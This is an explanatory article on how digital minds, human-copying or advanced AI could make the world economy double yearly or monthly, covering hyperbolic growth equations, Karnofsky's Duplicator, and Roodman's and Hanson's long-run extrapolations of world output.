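# Growth explosions from digital minds or advanced AI: what an economy doubling every year or every month would mean

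## Doubling times, and how growth can speed itself up

A growth explosion is a rise in the speed of economic growth so large that the world economy, which now doubles in about two decades, would double in a few years, a year or even a month. Arguments that this could happen usually start from one of two assumptions. The first is that minds will run as software (digital minds), so that anyone with enough computers can copy a skilled worker like a file. The second is that AI and robots will be able to do every kind of work, including making more robots.

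### Output today and how fast it doubles

Gross world product (GWP) is the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021) explains that GWP also equals the world's population times its average income, because the money people spend on goods and services becomes somebody's income. GWP can therefore double because there are twice as many people or because the same people earn twice as much.

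The World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2026) puts world GDP in 2025 at $118.35 trillion, 6% above 2024. Those figures are in current dollars, so the increase also reflects inflation and changes in exchange rates. Real growth was slower, at 3.5% in 2025, and is forecast to be 3.1% in 2026, according to International Monetary Fund (IMF) figures in ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). The April edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) forecasts growth of about 3.2% in the medium term, below the 3.7% average of 2000 to 2019.

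If output grows by a constant fraction *g* each year, its doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. At 3.1% that comes to 22.7 years.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Output after ten years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1% (forecast for 2026) | 22.7 years | 1.36 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 |
| 409,500% | 1 month | about 10³⁶ |

An economy that doubles every month is 4,096 times larger after one year. Nobody forecasts the last entry in the table, because growth that fast would have to stop long before ten years had passed.

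The 30% row is the usual threshold for "explosive growth". Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, chose it because it is roughly ten times the present rate, though nothing special happens at exactly 30%. Davidson illustrates the pace by speeding up past changes tenfold. Britain and the United States would have electrified their factories and homes in seven years, instead of the 70 years from 1880 to 1950. Going from the first commercial mobile phone in 1983 to 3.5 billion smartphone users would have taken four years.

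### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Every row of the table describes exponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate and the doubling time stay constant. Even an economy that doubles every month is growing exponentially if its doubling time stays at one month. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises as the economy gets bigger, so each doubling is quicker than the last.

One equation covers both cases. Write *Y* for output and *t* for time:

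$$\frac{dY}{dt} = aY^{1+b}$$

Dividing both sides by *Y* gives the growth rate, *aY^b*. The constant *a* sets the general pace, and *b* sets how strongly size feeds back into growth. If *b* is zero, size makes no difference and growth is exponential. If *b* is negative, growth slows as the economy expands. If *b* is positive, even slightly, growth is hyperbolic.

The solution takes one step of calculus, which Smith and Moore (2004), in *World Population Growth*, set as an exercise using the same equation for population. Put everything containing *Y* on one side and integrate. With *Y*₀ for output today and *g*₀ for today's growth rate, the result is

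$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{(1 - b\,g_0\,t)^{1/b}}$$

The denominator shrinks as time passes and reaches zero at

$$t^* = \frac{1}{b\,g_0}$$

at which point output is infinite. The size of the economy has dropped out of this date. Only today's growth rate and the strength of the feedback matter.

An economy that starts out growing by 3% a year, with *b* = 0.5, reaches infinite output after 1/(0.5 × 0.03), or about 67 years. The first doubling takes 19.5 years, the second 13.8, the third 9.8, the fourth 6.9 and the fifth 4.9, each about 71% as long as the one before. The tenth takes ten months and the twentieth about ten days. Infinitely many doublings follow, but they shorten so fast that they all fit into the remaining three and a half weeks.

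The acceleration would be hard to see for a long time. After ten years the hyperbolic economy is 38% larger than at the start, and an economy with steady 3% growth is 35% larger, a gap that an ordinary recession could hide. The hyperbolic economy's growth rate reaches 30% only in year 60, when its output is 100 times its starting level. By the time its output goes to infinity, the steady economy has grown about sevenfold.

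The date is also very sensitive to *b*, so anyone who predicts a date is in effect assuming a value of *b*. With *b* = 1 the same economy blows up after 33 years, and with *b* = 0.1 after 333.

### What a predicted infinity means

No economy will produce an infinite amount of anything. Robert Solow, whose growth model is the standard one in textbooks, joked that it is one thing for a quantity to pass any limit eventually, and another for it to "exceed any stated bound before Christmas". *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) quotes the joke but argues against using it to dismiss the equation. Infinities also appear in physics, where they mark the point at which a formula stops holding because something the modeller left out as too small to matter has started to matter.

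Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, takes the same view and notes that the equation ignores the time each round of feedback takes. In the equation, more output immediately produces more growth, but in practice somebody has to build a factory before it can make parts for the next one. If each round takes a fixed time, say a year, only a finite number of rounds fit in before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the total is finite however large the additions become. Output can become infinite by a given date only if the rounds shorten towards zero fast enough for infinitely many to fit in before it. Ord is writing about AI systems that help to design their successors, but the mathematics holds for any feedback loop.

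With rounds of fixed length, growth can't reach infinity, but it can still speed up from one round to the next, and doubling times can still fall. Ord thinks a likely course has three stages: the growth rate climbs while the loop is getting shorter, settles at some high constant rate once the loop can get no shorter, and falls as the process approaches a ceiling. A hyperbola could describe the first stage very well and be useless for the rest. Rising growth rates are therefore poor evidence of a coming singularity (in the mathematical sense, the point at which the formula goes to infinity). Ord's example is a quantity that grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If that pattern continued, the quantity would become enormous but never reach infinity.

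The blow-up date is best read as an upper limit on how long the equation can stay true.

### Labour, capital and ideas

The value of *b* depends on what an economy uses to produce things. Economists usually sort these inputs into labour (people working), capital (machines, buildings and equipment) and technology (knowledge of how to turn labour and capital into output).

Technology differs from the other inputs because ideas are non-rival, meaning that one person's use of an idea doesn't leave less of it for anyone else. Only one factory can use a particular machine at a time, but any number of factories can use the same solar panel design. Davidson, following the economist Paul Romer, concludes that if an economy duplicated every factory and every worker, its output would double without any new ideas, because the copies could use the existing ones. If its ideas also improved, output would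 more than double. Economists call this increasing returns.

Roodman illustrates the consequence with arithmetic. An economy starts with one unit of each input, technology included, and makes one unit of output per year. Over a generation it invests enough to add one unit to every input. Doubling the ordinary inputs doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. With four times the output, the economy can add four units to each input over the next generation, taking each from 2 to 6. Every input has tripled, so output rises ninefold, to 36. Another generation of investment at the same rate raises output to 1,764.

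With technology fixed, the sequence in the same example is 1, 2, 4, 8. The economy still accumulates inputs and reinvests its output, but its growth rate stays constant.

The continuous version of Roodman's economy has *b* = 0.5, the value in the worked example above. If technology keeps pace with the other inputs, output *Y* is proportional to the square of their quantity *K*. Investment adds to *K* in proportion to output, so *dY/dt* is proportional to *Y* to the power 1.5. Assuming that technology keeps pace is generous, because new ideas may get harder to find. If technology instead rises by only about 0.1% for each 1% rise in the other inputs, *b* falls to about 0.09. Growth is still hyperbolic, but an economy that starts at 3% growth takes some 370 years to blow up, so the acceleration hardly matters in practice.

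Growth in the richest countries has been steady since about 1900, even though technology has improved for two centuries with the help of growing research budgets. Davidson answers this objection to self-accelerating growth by pointing to labour. In Roodman's example, the economy can buy more of every input, including people. But since about 1880, people in rich countries have used extra income to live better and have had fewer children, so more output no longer produces more workers. When labour doesn't grow with output, extra capital brings diminishing returns, and better technology has to make up for that loss before growth can accelerate. Solow's model produces steady growth more simply, by assuming that labour and technology grow at rates the economy can't affect.

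### Machines that copy themselves, and machines that also improve

Davidson uses laptops to illustrate the role of labour. If a billion excellent laptops went to the workers who would gain most from them, GWP would rise. A second billion would help somewhat less. Once there were ten billion, another billion would make almost no difference, because nobody would be left to use them. If AI can use the laptops, users are no longer scarce, and each new batch of laptops, together with the AI to run it, can add as much as the last.

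In this case output is proportional to the stock of machines. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) gives the formula as *Y* = *AK*, where *K* is capital and *A* is a constant that stands for technology. Suppose machines worth 100 can make new machines worth 110 in a year, and 10% of the old ones wear out. If the economy reinvests everything, it has machines worth 200 at the end of the year and 400 a year later. If people consume half of what the machines make, growth is 45% a year and the doubling time is just under two years. Both growth rates are far above the threshold for explosive growth, and both are constant. The thought experiment of a machine that copies people works on the same principle, since it turns labour into something the economy can manufacture.

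For growth to become hyperbolic, *A* has to rise as the economy grows. More output must pay for more research, or for more AI researchers, and the research must yield machines that are cheaper, faster to build or more productive. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that this would happen in an economy of self-sustaining robots, because AI would keep improving robotics, and that industrial growth would therefore accelerate.

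Much confusion comes from treating the two claims as one. Doubts about hyperbolic growth (that ideas are getting harder to find, or that infinite output is absurd) don't weaken the claim that copying alone could double the economy every year. That claim depends on how quickly machines can reproduce themselves and whether they can do without people. And evidence that machines could copy themselves every year is no reason to expect the doubling time to fall to a month, which would require better technology.

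### Physical output and money value

GWP may not double every year even if the world makes twice as many goods every year. Statisticians cannot add tonnes of steel to hours of nursing. Instead, as the economist Philip Trammell explains, they calculate real growth by averaging the growth rates of all the different quantities, weighting each by its share of spending.

Suppose robots make half of what people buy, measured by spending, and humans provide the other half, such as live performance and personal care. If the output of robot-made goods doubles in a year and human services stay the same, real growth is 50%. If robot-made goods then become so cheap that they take only 5% of spending, the same doubling produces measured growth of only 5%. The forum post *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean* makes the same point about computer chips, arguing that real GDP mostly tracks goods that nobody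 has revolutionised, such as housing. The post also argues that it is reasonable to count an extra transistor for less today, when it helps somebody watch videos, than in 1960, when it helped to plan flights to the Moon.

Cheap goods do not always shrink in the accounts, because people may buy so much more of them that total spending rises. AI computing is a current example. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) describes work by the economists Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey, who find that US computing capacity for AI has grown by more than 200% a year, faster than spending on it. Spending rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025, or about 143% a year, according to the summary in Import AI's *AI oversight is difficult*. Korinek and McKelvey also estimate that output adjusted for quality, which accounts for better algorithms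 as well as better chips, grew by roughly 2,290% in 2024 and 2,271% in 2025. The industry therefore grew about 2.4-fold a year measured by spending, more than threefold by computing capacity and nearly 24-fold by quality-adjusted output.

Trammell thinks the gap could become much wider once general-purpose robots can build copies of themselves. Prosperity, by anybody's definition, could then explode without an explosion in GDP, or the reverse. This is one reason *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes its industrial expansion in terms of manufactured goods, buildings and infrastructure rather than GDP. Energy use, mining and heat depend on physical output, meaning the quantity of goods, materials and energy the economy produces, while tax receipts and debts depend on money value. A forecast that the economy will double every year is incomplete unless it specifies whether physical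 output or money value will double.

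## The Duplicator: an economy that can copy people

The thought experiment about copying people comes from *The Duplicator* (2021) by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. *The Duplicator* borrows a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that turns one boy into two identical boys. In Karnofsky's version, the copy of an adult is an adult with the original's skills and memories, so nobody has to raise or train it. The machine never wears out, but every copy costs something to make. When a reader asked whether anyone expects such a machine, Karnofsky replied that it stands in for digital people or advanced AI because it is easier to explain.

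Some of the gain would come from copying people who are hard to replace. Copies of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for the gene-editing tool CRISPR, could run the experiments the original has no time for, or retrain as physicists. Karnofsky's example of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, works less well. People want a chief executive's time largely because only one person has the authority to decide, and a hundred copies with that authority would soon know different things and overrule one another. But the argument about growth works even if everybody is average.

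### The loop, and how it broke

People have ideas, ideas raise output, the extra output supports more people, and more people have more ideas. In Karnofsky's illustration, two people live on two units of corn. Each has an idea that doubles the harvest, which brings it to eight units, enough for eight people. Those eight people have eight ideas. Good ideas are now harder to find, so each raises the harvest by only 50%, but together the eight ideas multiply it about 25-fold, to 205 units. Growth sped up even though each idea raised the harvest by a smaller percentage, because four times as many people were having ideas.

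The loop broke at the step where more output leads to more people. In the demographic transition, death rates usually fall first and birth rates follow after a lag, with population growing quickly in between (Fernández-Villaverde and Guner 2026, *Demographic Transitions*). World population growth peaked above 2% a year in the early 1960s and is now below 1%. The average number of births per woman fell from 5 in 1950 to 2.24 (IMF 2025, *The Debate over Falling Fertility*). Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think world fertility is probably already below the replacement rate, which they put at about 2.2. They expect population to peak at around 9 billion in 2056, three decades earlier than the United Nations does (Aris 2026, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*).

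Karnofsky's explanation, like Davidson's, is that people had fewer children as they became richer. But Fernández-Villaverde and Guner find that fertility declines began at widely varying incomes, and that a country was more likely to start one after its geographical or cultural neighbours had. Whatever the cause, the loop fails if extra output no longer produces extra people. Singapore has committed nearly S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives in its 2026 financial year, and its fertility rate in 2025 was 0.87, the lowest on record.

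The Duplicator would restore the loop, because an economy could buy copies of people. Copying would also be much faster than having children, since a population growing by 2% a year takes 35 years to double.

### A worked example

Karnofsky's example starts with 100 people who each produce one unit a year. A copy costs ten units, and 100 people have enough ideas in a year to raise productivity by 5%. All output goes into copies, so nobody consumes anything. Consuming half of the output would have the same effect as doubling the price of a copy.

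The first year's 100 units are enough to make ten copies. In the second year, 110 people produce 1.05 units each, or 115.5 units. For later years, the natural assumption is that the number of new ideas rises in proportion to population, so 110 people raise productivity by 5.5%. Each year, the number of people increases by a tenth of output, and productivity rises by 0.05% for every person. Allowing fractions of a person, third-year output is 134.6 units.

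The table shows 20 years of growth under this rule, alongside two slower economies. In the first, people still buy copies, but productivity rises by 5% a year regardless of population. In the second, productivity also rises by 5% a year, and population grows by 10% a year regardless of output.

| Year | People, if ideas rise with population | Output, if ideas rise with population | Output, with copying and steady 5% productivity growth | Output, with steady 10% population and 5% productivity growth |
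|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 110 | 115.5 | 115.5 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 122 | 134.6 | 134.0 | 133.4 |
| 5 | 151 | 189 | 183 | 178 |
| 10 | 302 | 607 | 439 | 366 |
| 15 | 1,085 | 6,429 | 1,235 | 752 |
| 18 | 8,941 | 404,000 | 2,519 | 1,158 |
| 20 | 1.27 million | 8.07 billion | 4,236 | 1,545 |

With the full loop, growth passes 30% a year in year 10, and from year 15 output more than doubles every year. By year 26, output exceeds about 10³⁰⁸, the largest number an ordinary spreadsheet can handle. Karnofsky's own spreadsheet ended in error messages for this reason, while a version with an exponentially growing population ran for about 1,000 years without errors. The economy in the last column keeps doubling every 4.8 years indefinitely.

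Growth also accelerates in the economy with copying and steady productivity growth, from 15.5% a year to just over 30% by year 20. A copy always costs ten units, but each person produces more every year, so the price of a copy falls from ten years of one person's output to about four.

Output stays finite in all of these columns because each round of copying takes a full year, so Ord's argument about rounds of fixed length applies. If new copies and ideas contributed immediately, output in the full loop would reach infinity after 13.9 years.

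### The loop as equations

Write *N* for the number of people and *A* for the level of technology, measured as output per person, so that total output is *AN*. The growth rates of people and technology are

$$\frac{1}{N}\frac{dN}{dt} = cA, \qquad \frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta N^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

The constant *c*, which is 0.1 in the example, is the share of output spent on copies divided by the price of a copy in goods. Ord takes the second equation from the economist Charles Jones to study AI systems that improve AI, replacing people with computing power multiplied by software efficiency. The constant δ sets the pace of research. If λ is below 1, researchers partly duplicate one another's work, so twice as many make less than twice the progress. A positive β means that ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Karnofsky's example has λ = 1 and β = 0.

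*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses values less favorable to growth, λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4. At that β, each doubling of technology makes the next percentage gain more than five times as hard, so technological progress would become very slow if the population stayed constant.

It doesn't slow to a crawl if the population can buy copies of itself. Call the two growth rates *g_N* and *g_A*. Since *g_N* equals *cA*, it rises whenever technology does, at the rate *g_A*. Meanwhile *g_A* changes at the rate λ*g_N* − β*g_A*, with more people pushing it up and harder ideas pulling it down. If technology grows slowly compared with population, the first effect wins and *g_A* catches up. If it grows quickly, the second wins and *g_A* falls back relative to *g_N*. The ratio of *g_A* to *g_N* settles at λ/(1 + β), which gives

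$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \frac{\lambda c}{1+\beta}A^2$$

This is the hyperbolic equation with *b* = 1, and from any level of technology *A* it reaches infinity after

$$t^* = \frac{1+\beta}{\lambda c A}$$

A larger β delays infinite output but never prevents it. If the example keeps its initial growth rates of 10% for people and 5% for technology but uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, output becomes infinite after about 37 years instead of 13.9.

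All this assumes that the price of a copy in goods stays the same, an assumption that a fixed supply of land or energy would undermine. If production depends on a fixed resource *R* with a weight *s*, output per person becomes *A*(*R*/*N*)^*s*, so each new copy makes everyone slightly less productive. Doubling the population at a given level of technology lowers output per person by 7% if *s* is 0.1 and by 19% if it is 0.3. New ideas then have to make up for crowding as well as for becoming harder to find. If β is large enough, they can fail to, and growth slows. Growth models with fixed resources give the exact threshold. Running a copy may also require the fixed resource. If every copy needs a kilowatt and the supply of power is fixed, the population stops growing once all of it is in use, until somebody finds a way to run a mind on less.

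With technology frozen, population still grows at the rate *cA*. If the economy spends everything on copies, it doubles every year when a copy costs one year of a person's output, and every month when it costs a month's. In the worked example a copy costs ten years' output, so copying alone doubles the economy every 7.3 years. Karnofsky writes that an economy with a Duplicator could double "every year or month", but gives no price for a copy beyond the illustrative ten units. Doubling that fast requires either cheap copies or enough time for the loop to make them cheap before resources run short.

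### What digital people add

In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky replaces the Duplicator with software. A digital person is a detailed computer simulation of a particular person in a virtual environment. Karnofsky drew heavily on Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* to describe what digital people could do that duplicated humans could not.

Digital minds could run at different speeds, perhaps thousands or millions of times faster than a biological person, or more slowly to save money. A mind that runs ten times as fast does ten years of work in a year, but it needs at least ten times the computing, and probably more, because the cost of hardware rises disproportionately with its speed. The extra speed is useful for work that is hard to divide. If each step of a proof depends on the last, one fast mind can write it in a tenth of the time, which ten people working at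 normal speed can't do. A large project could also speed up whichever team is running late.

Temporary copies are a second addition. A digital person could make several hundred copies to learn a skill or work on a problem in different ways, then keep and copy the most successful one. In the equations this raises *A* as well as *N*, since the average worker gets better. The other temporary copies could retire and run slowly at little cost, which might make people more willing to create them. Since software can return to a saved state, a digital worker could start every job already trained for it.

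Digital people would lack bodies, which Karnofsky considers a minor handicap. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, he argues that they need only be able to expand the supply of computers, which takes raw materials, design, manufacturing and energy. They could do the design work entirely in software, and robots could in principle do the mining and manufacturing. If robots can't, the population of digital people can grow only as fast as humans build data centres and power stations.

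Nobody can make a digital person today. Karnofsky's *Digital People FAQ* identifies neuroscience as the hard part, because researchers don't know enough about what a brain does to simulate one. Karnofsky guesses that present-day computers might be able to run the simulation. He expects that if digital people arrive in the next few decades, it will be because advanced AI has sped up the research.

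### Objections to the loop

A thousand copies of one physicist would start with the same knowledge and habits of thought, and might well have the same ideas. A low λ represents this overlap, and halving λ doubles the waiting time *t**. Even if extra copies had no new ideas at all, the growth rate would still double within 20 years, as in the table's fourth column, as long as the originals kept up their 5%. Copies would also diverge after living apart for a while, particularly if they had trained in different fields.

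The trade-off between numbers and ability is a more serious problem. The equations add researchers together, so enough weak ones can replace any strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out the absurd implication that some number of first-year computing students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. The Duplicator mostly avoids this problem because it could copy Radford, whereas AI companies can copy only the systems they have. Tadepalli models AI research with fixed hardware and human staff. In this model, more efficient software effectively increases the number of AI researchers, but tasks that AI cannot do limit overall progress however many copies there are. Progress keeps accelerating only if efficiency and the range of tasks AI can do both improve fast enough. That happened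 in 49% of simulations that varied the uncertain inputs.

Copies also need hardware and energy, and research needs laboratories. The values in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* give an idea of how much this matters. With λ = 0.75, speeding up technological progress tenfold at a given level of technology takes about 21 times as many minds if minds are the only input. If physical labour and equipment carry 30% of the weight in research and don't increase at all, it takes about 80 times as many. That number falls if the economy can also build laboratories and power plants, but no amount of output makes more land, sunlight or atoms on Earth.

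Finally, people have to want to make copies. People in rich countries could have had more children but chose other things, and they might treat copies the same way. The law could also discourage copying. The *Digital People FAQ* describes a scenario in which digital people have full legal rights, and anybody who makes a copy must first buy it a server contract long enough to guarantee a reasonably long life. If that raised the price of a copy from 10 units to 100, the population in the worked example would at first grow by 1% a year, about as fast as the world's does now. With instant feedback, infinite output would then be 40 years away instead of 14, a delay as long as a large increase in the difficulty of research could cause.

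Even if most people were reluctant to copy themselves, a small minority could sustain the feedback loop. If one person in a hundred makes copies, the copies do the same, and the group grows by 10% a year, it will outnumber everyone else after 49 years. If the group doubles every year, it will take seven years. Karnofsky worries about a race in which people copy themselves as fast as they can to dominate the population.

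Companies that own digital workers or AI systems would instead make another copy whenever it was likely to earn more than it cost. Copies would compete for work, so their earnings would fall as their numbers rose. In Hanson's account of such an economy, earnings fall towards the cost of running a copy. At that point owners would stop making copies until a new idea made the hardware cheaper or the workers more productive.

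## World output since prehistory: two ways to extend the record

Economic growth has sped up over most of history, as we would expect if larger populations have more ideas and more ideas support larger populations. The earliest doublings of world output probably took thousands of years, and the one that ended in 2019 took 19. Researchers have extended this record into the future in two ways. One is to fit a single hyperbola, which goes to infinity around the middle of this century. The other is to divide the past into a few long periods of steady growth, each more than a hundred times as fast as the last, and to ask how fast the next would be. Both methods depend on estimates of output for times when nobody measured it.

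### Output before anyone measured it

For the distant past, economists estimate world output by multiplying a guess at population by a guess at income per person. Roodman starts in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people and assumes each had an income of $400 a year in 1990 dollars, the economic historian Angus Maddison's figure for bare subsistence, for a total of $1.6 billion. The figure for 2019 is $73.6 trillion, about 46,000 times as much. Since most people lived barely above subsistence until about 1800, the early part of the series is essentially a population estimate expressed in dollars.

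The population figures come from sources such as ancient Chinese and Roman censuses, and from studies of how many people a given kind of farming can feed. Published world totals rarely differ by more than 30%, but this agreement is limited evidence of accuracy because researchers copied and adjusted one another's numbers, as Roodman (2020) points out in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. One database gives error margins of ±5% for 1900, ±25% for 1700, ±75% for the year 1 and ±100% for 10,000 BCE.

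Incomes are even harder to estimate. Maddison's estimates cover the years 1, 1000 and 1500 and then become more frequent. To fill the gaps, Roodman assumes that income per person rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows income per person falling slightly, from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, although historians think the Black Death left surviving Europeans better off. An earlier series by the economist Brad De Long infers income from the speed of population growth. Both series rely partly on a theory about how population and income move together, so neither can independently test that theory.

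The record has only two or three population figures for the time before farming. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, uses 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BCE. The first figure comes from genetic evidence about the ancestors of people alive today, and those ancestors may have been a small part of the population at the time. The second looks like an arithmetic error, because Roodman multiplied the land area and population density in the original source and got 9.65 million. Roodman instead uses figures published in 1960, arguing that nobody has obviously improved on them.

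### A single curve

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ. They reasoned that animals in a crowded environment compete, but that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger human population might grow faster. With *t* as the calendar year, their formula was

$$N(t) = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

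Because the exponent is almost 1, population doubles whenever the time left until 2026.87 halves. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) gives the doubling time implied by the formula as five years in 2016 and six months at the end of 2025.

The decimal corresponds to 13 November 2026, a Friday and von Foerster's birthday. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist interviewed in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), calls the exact day a joke and notes that von Foerster's paper gave an error of five and a half years either way. The formula did well for three decades. For 1993 it gives 5.5 billion people, close to the true number. For 2020 it gives 27 billion, when the world had fewer than 8 billion. It failed because people chose to have fewer children, a possibility Cohen says von Foerster didn't allow for.

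The economist Michael Kremer supplied a fuller economic argument in 1993. In Kremer's model people live at subsistence, so better technology results in more people and leaves incomes where they were. In the notation used for the Duplicator, output per person is *A*(*R*/*N*)^*s*, where *R* is now the fixed supply of land. If that quantity stays at subsistence, each 1% rise in technology *A* supports 1/*s* per cent more people. If everyone has the same chance of inventing something, technology grows at a rate δ*N*, and therefore

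$$\frac{1}{N}\frac{dN}{dt} = \frac{\delta}{s}N$$

This is the hyperbolic equation with *b* = 1. Kremer tested it on population figures going back a million years, comparing the growth rate in each interval with the population at its start. Roodman reports that the estimate of *b* for the period up to 1960 was 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11.

Kremer also found something close to a natural experiment. When the ice sheets melted, rising seas divided humanity into groups that had almost no contact until about 1500. If more people have more ideas, regions with more land, and so more people at the start, should have made more technical progress and become more densely settled. Eurasia and Africa together did have the highest density in 1500, followed by the Americas and then Australia. Tasmania's few thousand inhabitants had simpler tools than mainland Australians. The population died out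 on tiny Flinders Island, between Tasmania and the mainland.

The experiment supports the link from population to ideas, and it doesn't depend on knowing the world's population in 5000 BCE. But it has only five cases, and Eurasia had other advantages, including more plants and animals that people could domesticate. It also can't be used to estimate *b*, which determines the date of a blow-up. Roodman looked into fitting separate curves to separate regions before 1500, which would have been a stronger test, but the figures for the Americas were too few and too uncertain.

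### Roodman's blow-up date

Von Foerster drew a smooth curve through the points. Roodman instead treats history as a process that random events can push off course for centuries. The growth rate at each instant is the sum of a term that depends on the size of output, as in the hyperbolic equation, a constant, and a random shock. A plague or an early invention changes the size of the economy, which changes its later growth. The model assigns a probability distribution to output at each date in the record, given output at the previous date. Roodman then finds the parameters that make the whole record most likely.

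Simulated histories that start from 10,000 BCE vary widely. One takes off by 3000 BCE, and some still haven't by 5000 CE. Actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 simulations, which is a good fit for a model with four parameters.

The estimate of *b* is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of world output raises the growth rate by about 46%. In half of the simulations starting from the 2019 level, output reaches infinity by 2047. The 95% confidence range for that median year is plus or minus 16 years.

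Errors in the ancient figures change the date fairly little. When Roodman shifts every observation up or down by its full margin of error, the median moves only to 2043 or 2050. Including the three guesses from before 10,000 BCE gives 2041 or 2060, depending on whether the series has annual figures after 1950. But with both the prehistoric guesses and the annual figures included, the fitted model implies that humanity, starting a million years ago, had a 98% chance of never taking off. Although the model describes the last 12,000 years well, it makes the preceding million years and humanity's eventual takeoff look very unlikely.

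In the fitted model, the chance that growth never explodes is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. That figure holds only if the equation is right and stays right, so it isn't an estimate of the real-world probability. Even if the equation were correct, the date of the explosion would remain uncertain. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) analyse a hyperbolic process in which improvements arrive at random times. They prove that uncertainty about the date doesn't shrink relative to the time remaining as the explosion approaches, even for a forecaster who knows every parameter. They study AI software, but the result comes from the feedback in the process itself.

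Roodman's most revealing test fits the model only to data from before a given year, simulates forward, and compares the simulations with actual output in that year. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. The last four observations, all since 1990, are low. If the model were right, high and low results would be scattered at random. Three very high results in a row suggest that the nineteenth century broke with the earlier pattern, as the rival interpretation would predict.

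### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson describes history as a sequence of exponential modes, in each of which the economy doubles at regular intervals. A mode ends when a new and much faster way of growing, which began as a small part of the economy, becomes large enough to determine the growth rate of the whole. The table gives Hanson's preferred fit. The speed-up is the previous doubling time divided by the new one.

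| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Doublings during the mode | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | about 16 (brain size) | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 8.9 | 152 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.6 | 246 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 | 144 |

Output grew by a factor of about 480 under hunting and 190 under farming. Hanson credits industry with more than nine doublings before its official start because he counts how far output has risen above what farming alone would have produced.

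The fit also measures how abruptly one mode gave way to the next. Farming replaced hunting abruptly, presumably because they competed for the same land and labour. The transition from farming to industry has been slow because each helped the other. Better farming freed workers for factories, and factories made better farm tools. According to the fit, this transition was only half complete in 2020.

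To get a forecast, Hanson assumes that the next speed-up will resemble one of the earlier three. Dividing 6.3 years by 246, 152 and 144 gives doubling times between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks, which Hanson called "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". Later, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson rounded the past doubling times to a quarter of a million years, a thousand years and fifteen years, and the forecast to about a month. Hanson also expects an economy of brain emulations to double roughly every month.

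The precision comes from three numbers that happen to be similar. If Hanson is right that every speed-up is an independent draw from the same distribution, the fourth has only an even chance of falling between the lowest and highest of the first three. One of those three, the change from growing brains to growing human populations, was hardly an economic transition. Without it, the chance that the next draw falls between the remaining two is one in three.

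The forecast also depends on how Hanson combines the modes. A simpler version adds up four exponentials. It fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% compared with 1.7%, and it gives industry a doubling time of 15 years. But it needs an extra mode between farming and industry, with a doubling time of 58 years, which Hanson found hard to interpret. Extrapolating from this version in the same way gives a next doubling time of about three weeks, five weeks, one year or four years.

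As a check, Hanson refitted both versions to data from before 1900. Output grew 37-fold over the twentieth century. The four-exponential version predicted 35-fold growth, and the preferred version predicted 22-fold. Neither result tests the forecast of a new growth mode, since none appeared in that period.

Hanson has less evidence for the timing of the next mode. If the industrial mode lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming, the next mode should have begun in 1976 or 1996, before the paper was finished. Matching the 16 doublings of brain size gives 2072. A different way of counting doublings gives 2067, 2075 or 2120.

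### Garfinkel's critique and Roodman's reply

Hanson also fitted a hyperbola to world output over the same two million years. It had an average error of 10% and went to infinity in 2004. Comparing its fit with that of a sum of four exponentials isn't quite fair, because the sum has many more parameters, and extra parameters nearly always improve a fit.

In 2020 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued against the hyperbola without relying on Hanson's curve. He doubts that any model with one variable and a few constants could describe ten thousand years of economic history. Hunters couldn't accumulate much capital because they kept moving. Farming societies got nearly all their energy from plants and animals, and organised research hardly existed. Such differences could easily have limited growth to different rates in different eras. Archaeological dating also suggests that population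 growth jumped in several regions at different times, around when each began intensive farming.

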